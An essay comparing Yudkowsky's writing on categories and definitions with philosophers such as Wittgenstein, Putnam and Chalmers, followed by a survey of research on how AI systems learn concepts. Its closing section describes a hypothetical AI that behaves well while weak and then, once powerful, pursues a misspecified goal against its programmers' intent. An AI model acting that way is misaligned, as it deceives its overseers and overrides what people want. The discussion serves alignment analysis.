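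Wittgenstein covers far more of language than Yudkowsky does. He describes a builder who shouts "Slab!" to an assistant, who brings one. "Five slabs" can be a report or an order, depending on what the speakers are doing, and "Help!" isn't the name of anything. Wittgenstein accepts that naming a thing is like attaching a label to it, but he says this only prepares the word for use, and he asks what that use is. Yudkowsky has a good answer for words like "tiger". He says the label lets people guess at properties they haven't seen and pass those guesses on, but this doesn't explain what a builder is doing when he shouts an order.

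### Can a brain settle what a word means?

In the series' closing list, Yudkowsky says it is a mistake to think that a meaning belongs to the word itself, when really a brain has attached a label to a concept. Many philosophers would say this leaves out an important point from semantic externalism, that what a person means depends partly on the world and on other speakers.

Putnam made the best-known case for it in 1975. He imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earthling and a double on the other planet could have had the same ideas about "water", but Putnam argued that their words applied to different substances. He also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still applied only to elms because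 he relied on people who could tell the difference.

In 1979 Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. But if he had lived the same life among people who used "arthritis" more broadly, he would have meant something else by it and could have been right.

These cases are a problem for Yudkowsky's view that a concept's extension is whatever the person applies the word to. On that view, if Putnam pointed at a beech and called it an elm, the beech would belong to the extension of his "elm" concept, and he wouldn't have made a mistake. The patient couldn't be wrong about his thigh either.

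Yudkowsky could repair this by saying that a person's concept can include an instruction to defer to others, such as "the tree that botanists call an elm". His own example of naming the red light "Mars" already gives the world a role. With that repair, the label in the brain explains how a person uses a word, but whether the use is correct depends partly on other people and the world. Externalists could still accept his main point, since they don't think words have meanings by themselves either.

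If the community decides what a word means, as externalism holds, a dictionary may show that one side of an argument is right, but this usually doesn't matter. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, explains why in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starting from a story by the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Chalmers adds to the story that both sides use "go round" with their community's meaning, and that the community has only one. One side is now right and the other wrong, but they still agree about every movement the man and the squirrel made, so Chalmers counts this as a verbal dispute.

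Some externalists reply that it is still worth getting the answer right. Chalmers imagines a prize that someone will pay only if the man goes round the squirrel. The claimants could settle the matter by finding out how people use "go round". He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle, which would matter if it determined where an asteroid was heading, and which studying how people talk would not help resolve.

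### Chalmers's method of elimination

Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is verbal by having the two sides stop using the key term and any undisputed synonyms. They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where the disagreement is part of the original one and isn't itself verbal. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something real, and they can argue about that instead. If they can't tell whether the new disagreement is verbal, they ban another word and try again. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception.

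Chalmers also offers a rough test for whether one disagreement is part of another. Suppose two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer and whether he stabbed the victim. The question about the stabbing is part of the question about murder if agreeing that he did it would lead them to agree that he is a murderer, and agreeing that he didn't would lead them to agree that he isn't. Chalmers rules out answers that bring agreement only by settling what the word means. Two people might stop arguing about Pluto once they agreed on who was president of the astronomical society, if they both let the president decide what "planet" means, but that wouldn't make their dispute one about Pluto.

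Chalmers's method is very close to Yudkowsky's taboo, including the advice to ban synonyms and keep going. Chalmers is more careful about what counts as success. Yudkowsky asks people what they expect to see, whereas Chalmers accepts any real disagreement that remains after the word is banned. In a dispute about free will, for example, two people might find they still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame in a world where earlier events determine every choice.

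Yudkowsky and Chalmers also disagree about new words: Yudkowsky tells people not to coin a substitute for "free will", but Chalmers recommends coining two. One side of the debate might use "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants, and the other might use "freedom₂" for the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If both sides agree about how valuable each ability is and what responsibility it brings, they disagree only about the name. Yudkowsky's rule guards against a new word that hides the old confusion, a danger Chalmers avoids by defining each new word explicitly.

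Chalmers sets two limits on the method. The first is that words sometimes matter. A court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and the Monty Python customer who paid five pounds for an argument can reasonably complain about getting only contradiction. If a community decides that an act is "torture", people will feel differently about it, even if a philosopher has distinguished two senses of the word.

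In such cases people can still argue about what a word ought to mean. Chalmers calls this "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he takes from Charles Sanders Peirce, and he thinks the astronomers' debate about Pluto was an example. He also cites Sally Haslanger, who suggests giving "gender" and "race" the meanings that best serve people's practical purposes. Much of the dispute between Davis and Alexander over "woman" is also about what the word ought to mean.

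The second limit is the exception to the method, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. Imagine a language whose only descriptive word is "tall". If its speakers ban that word, they can no longer say what they disagree about, though they may still disagree about someone's height. Chalmers thinks English has a few words like this. Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If they ban "conscious", they can fall back on "has experiences", but if they ban that too, they run out of words. The same thing happens with "right" and "ought" in moral arguments. Chalmers calls these bedrock concepts. In the slides for his talk *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he also includes some concepts from logic and mathematics.

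The exception lets people who run out of things to say avoid losing an argument by claiming to have reached bedrock. Chalmers says that claim is rarely plausible. Nobody would believe it about "car", because two people who agreed on every other fact about a vehicle could only be disagreeing about the word. But he has no mechanical test for the harder cases. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that once people know what a mind can do, further questions about whether it is conscious are empty. Anyone who treats different predictions as the only sign of a real disagreement will side with Dennett about the mouse. Yudkowsky's version of the rule encourages that conclusion but includes no argument for it.

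### Did Yudkowsky reinvent philosophy?

LessWrong's critics have often said that Yudkowsky unknowingly repackages twentieth-century philosophy in the series. In 2020 Reason offered bounties to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or Alexander had presented as their own. The resulting study doesn't settle the question, partly because a full answer would take years of reading and partly because Yudkowsky names many of his sources.

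Those sources include Peirce and James, the founders of pragmatism, who judged ideas by the practical difference they make. They also include General Semantics, a programme for clearer thinking that Alfred Korzybski founded in the 1930s and S. I. Hayakawa popularised. LessWrong's favourite warning against confusing the map with the territory comes from Korzybski. The psychology owes much to Eleanor Rosch's 1970s research on typical and less typical members of categories. Reason says that Wittgenstein's book inspired Rosch's theory. If so, Yudkowsky's clusters resemble Wittgenstein's family resemblances partly because they derive from them.

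Reason writes that Chalmers put forward a method nearly identical to taboo several years after Yudkowsky's post. Chalmers did publish later, but in his paper he thanks audiences who heard the material between 2005 and 2007, and he says in a footnote that he had already applied the method in a 2005 conference talk about physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Yudkowsky's series began in February 2008, so Chalmers can't have got the method from it. The reference list in Chalmers's online manuscript doesn't mention Yudkowsky. There is also no sign that Yudkowsky knew of the talks, and he says he took the idea from a party game. They probably arrived at it separately, a century after James had dissolved the squirrel dispute by distinguishing two senses of "go round".

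Reason also interviewed Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher at the University of Illinois who read LessWrong as a graduate student. He thought most of what he read there was like "high-level amateur, low-level professional discourse in philosophy". The site had its own style, but its views weren't far from those of some respectable philosophy departments. Livengood trained at Pittsburgh, one of the more scientific departments, so he was comparing LessWrong with the part of the profession most like it.

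Much of LessWrong's scorn for philosophers concerns conceptual analysis, the practice of proposing a definition, looking for counterexamples and patching it. Livengood traces this practice to Socrates, and says the philosopher David Lewis spent decades revising an account of causation in much the same way. Some philosophers now prefer conceptual engineering, which means changing a concept so that it serves a particular purpose better. Livengood's example is the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who learns from philosophers' puzzle cases about causation but adjusts his definition to suit the problem he is working on.

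Reason concludes that recent philosophy mostly supports LessWrong's view of language, but that philosophers reached it first. Yudkowsky's attack on definitions would have surprised few philosophers who had read Wittgenstein, though Reason says many of their colleagues kept doing conceptual analysis anyway.

Other critics call the series a revival of logical positivism, an early twentieth-century movement that tied the meaning of a statement to how one could check it. Reason thinks this is a misreading, because the series argues against the positivists' view of definitions. The comparison fits the taboo technique better, since Yudkowsky wants people to say what they expect to observe. Livengood thinks this is a healthy habit, even though philosophers have never turned it into a theory of meaning without counterexamples.

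Livengood also sees a limit to Korzybski's metaphor of map and territory, one that applies to the whole series. Sometimes making the map makes the territory, as with a banknote, which is money only because people treat it as money. Yudkowsky's tigers and bleggs would be the same whatever anyone called them, so his examples give him little reason to deal with such cases.

It is therefore fair to call most of the individual ideas reinventions, but not to claim that Yudkowsky borrowed them unknowingly. His use of probability and information theory to judge categories has the least precedent in Wittgenstein or Chalmers. The mathematics was also standard by 2008, but neither philosopher offers a way to calculate how much a listener learns from a word.

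## What does it imply about how AI systems learn concepts?

People who teach a machine by example can't directly see which category boundary it has learned. Yudkowsky applied the series to this problem in two posts from August 2008, *Unnatural Categories* and *Magical Categories*. Both cite the series' argument that the number of possible concepts is astronomically large.

### The smiling-faces argument

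*Magical Categories* is a reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that engineers could build machines that love humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then use what those machines had learned as the basic values of more complex ones. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would surely be able to tell smiley faces from happy people, since people can do so easily.

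Yudkowsky replied that seeing a difference between two things doesn't settle whether both count as smiles. His argument has three premises:

1. Any realistic set of labelled examples fits many different boundaries.
2. The examples don't choose between those boundaries. The learner's inductive bias does, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others.
3. The boundaries people want for words like "happiness" depend on their values, including in cases nobody has met yet, so the examples may contain no trace of them.

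A learner can therefore agree with its teachers about every training example and disagree about the first molecular smiley face it meets.

For the first premise, Yudkowsky extends the series' count of concepts to pictures. A 256×256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that power.

He illustrates the second with an old story that he couldn't trace to a source. Army researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks among trees, and it then classified another 100 correctly. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

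*Unnatural Categories* addresses the third premise. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. For example, one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal, because they care much more about brains. Examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone with severe brain damage, because no Greek faced that question.

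Even "paperclip" can become an unnatural category when someone values paperclips for their own sake. People can usually settle whether something is a paperclip by trying to hold papers together with it, but no such test shows whether a molecule-sized one counts for that person. One reader added that people can invent new categories when their surroundings change, but that someone handing over a goal has to convey the whole concept, including its grey areas.

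The counting argument proves little without the third premise, because it applies equally to bleggs, which people learn from a few examples. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) gives a good counterexample from machine learning. Researchers trained a small network on 80 percent of the addition problems modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. There are 3,481 such problems, so about 696 were left over, and the number of ways to answer those has more than 1,200 digits. The network nonetheless learned a method that gave the right answers. Its inductive bias overwhelmingly favoured the right rule, but the structure of arithmetic makes that rule simple. If Yudkowsky is right about happiness, its boundary has no comparably simple rule.

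### Would other minds find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, is more hopeful about many concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure leads many different learners to the same ones. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when this must happen.

They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between those parts with a latent, a variable that neither observes directly. The two latents may be quite different. Alice's latent, Λ, is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

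- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ say nothing more about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any fair-sized chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once that is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one.

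Mediation is the conditional independence that the series uses, and it holds for glow and metal in the factory. Redundancy adds that each property should identify the category by itself, which is nearly true of bleggs. If glow and metal each indicate the type with 98 percent reliability, either one leaves only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the type. The category of green-eyed, black-haired "wiggins" fails redundancy because green eyes alone don't reveal whether someone is a wiggin. It fails mediation because, among people who aren't wiggins, green eyes rule out black hair.

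By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent has to carry everything that X₁ and X₂ reveal about each other, so if X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, his must contain it too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice has a guarantee only if she could work out hers from either one alone.

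The result also holds approximately. With the factory's figures and equal numbers of bleggs and rubes, a sorter starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about an object's type. Any other concept that makes glow and metal independent would leave at most about 0.28 bits of that uncertainty.

This theorem gives a precise version of the claim that some categories belong to the world, but only for reasoners who already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to find natural latents, but they don't prove it. The theorem also doesn't show that "happiness" is a natural latent. If it isn't, Alice has no guarantee that Bob's concepts contain hers. The paper bears on Yudkowsky's series, but its five references don't include him.

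Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as evidence that concepts converge. It says that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures exaggerate this trend, because larger networks score as more alike even when they are unrelated. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 pictures with matching text, and shuffled the matches to see how much similarity chance would produce.

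The correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. But for a measure of whether two models pick the same nearest neighbours for each item, the correlation with ability was still about 0.85. That is encouraging for the cluster theory, which depends on which things lie close together. It doesn't show that models would draw the same boundary through borderline cases, which is what worried Yudkowsky.

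Some similarity between models also comes from network design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that network size can inflate the measure used, but these figures are still a reason not to treat every similarity between models as a discovery about the world.

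### Do language models sort things as people do?

Researchers have compared language models with people directly, starting from Rosch's psychology rather than from Yudkowsky. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from three classic studies of typicality, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. An algorithm sorted the items into clusters using the lists of numbers with which more than 40 models represent words. The models scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times larger.

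The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues checked whether the names of typical birds, such as "robin", lie closer to the word "bird" than the names of unusual ones, such as "penguin". For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. This test may be too strict, because the word "bird" needn't lie at the center of the bird names.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. They base this on a score that combines mutual information with the spread of items inside each cluster, where lower is better. The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But the clustering algorithm was designed to minimise that spread, and the researchers measured the spread in the models' own representations, so the human categories were at a disadvantage.

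Models favour typical examples when they answer questions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name members of various categories. When asked for a tree, 95 percent said oak, compared with 31 percent of people who gave it as their first answer in earlier surveys. Across 14 categories, the most common answer made up 75 percent of the models' responses but only 34 percent of people's. Models and people had the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14. So models seem to have strong prototypes, but often not the same ones as people. The surveys of people used a different procedure, which may account for part of the difference.

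It isn't clear whether larger models will close this gap. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models' ratings of 766 words with those of 20 people, and found that larger models came closer to the human pattern. But *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked at the properties that 21 models associate with abstract concepts and found no reliable benefit from size. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Abstract concepts matter more for Yudkowsky's argument than birds and trees do, because "happiness" is one of them.

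### Is there a central unit?

Yudkowsky's second network has a single unit that stands for "blegg". Trained networks usually spread a concept over many units, each of which also helps to represent other concepts, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains. But *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that high-level concepts often behave roughly like directions in a network's space of possible states. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of many units' activity, which gives one number per input that the rest of the network can use much like a central unit. Yudkowsky's diagram could therefore describe what such a network computes, even though the network has no single "blegg" unit.

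Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In the simplest case, each human concept would have one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a yes-or-no fact about position that was spread over at least ten features in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. A feature can also respond to many examples of a concept but miss others.

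In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the tests by Shani and colleagues, counting two words as similar if they activated the same features. In their main test, on a small Google model, this recovered human categories no better than the original method, and the correlations with typicality were close to zero. They also added adjectives to nouns, which changed the active features much more than it would change people's idea of the object. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" ought to stay active.

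Some features, however, seem to belong to the model rather than to the autoencoder used to find them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on five different kinds of data and found that any two shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features. With a simpler statistical method, the overlap was at most 15 percent. But researchers can't yet rely on a feature's label to tell where the boundary of the model's concept lies. None of this tests Yudkowsky's guess about human brains.

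### Knowing a category and pursuing it

Learning the right concept would not make Hibbard's machine safe, because its programmers gave it the wrong goal. Yudkowsky supposes that it learns exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles.

A machine could also understand what people want and still pursue something else. LessWrong has had a slogan for this since 2013: "The genie knows, but doesn't care." The reasoning is that programmers have to give a machine its goals before it is clever enough to grasp what they meant, and once it does grasp this, it has no reason to change those goals.

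Davis's 2023 post is a debate between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia, over whether language models weaken this argument. Doomimir repeats the slogan when Simplicia shows him GPT-4 agreeing to let people correct it. He compares the model to a captured alien forced to act in a play, who can learn an obedient character's lines without being obedient. Simplicia answers that the alien had its own goals before it learned the part, whereas a language model learns how to behave from human examples. If someone says "I spilled something", such a model can work out that a robot should fetch a sponge.

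Simplicia also points out that modern humans still eat, make friends and tell stories as their ancestors did, so behaviour can carry over to new surroundings. Doomimir objects that this counts as success only under a "value-laden category", a point Yudkowsky made in 2008. Davis doesn't declare a winner, and Simplicia claims only that disaster isn't certain.

Language models change one assumption behind the slogan. They learn many human concepts from text before developers train them to be helpful and safe, so developers can try to point them towards a concept they already have. Researchers need experiments to find out whether that works.

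*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examines moral categories in 23 models with public weights. In 18 of them, the internal representations of typical caring and typical harmful acts were more alike than opposed. Even at each model's best layer, the correlation between an act's closeness to the typical case in its category and human judgements of how clearly it belonged there averaged only 0.37.

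They then trained four models in two ways on the same 251,334 human judgements. The first method rewarded correct answers to moral questions. The models soon answered about 70 to 78 percent correctly, but their internal grouping of moral cases barely changed. They also became easier to trick into harmful answers with disguised requests. The second method rearranged the internal groupings to match people's, without grading answers. Moral answers improved only slightly, but the models became harder to trick. A control with shuffled labels produced a smaller improvement of the same kind, so not all of the benefit came from learning human moral categories.

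Li and colleagues' results support Yudkowsky's warning that a learner can give the right answers without having learned the boundary its teachers intended. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI that understood what people wanted would act on it. The study measured how models sort moral cases and how well they resist manipulation, and a model could do both as well as a person while still pursuing goals that nobody intended.
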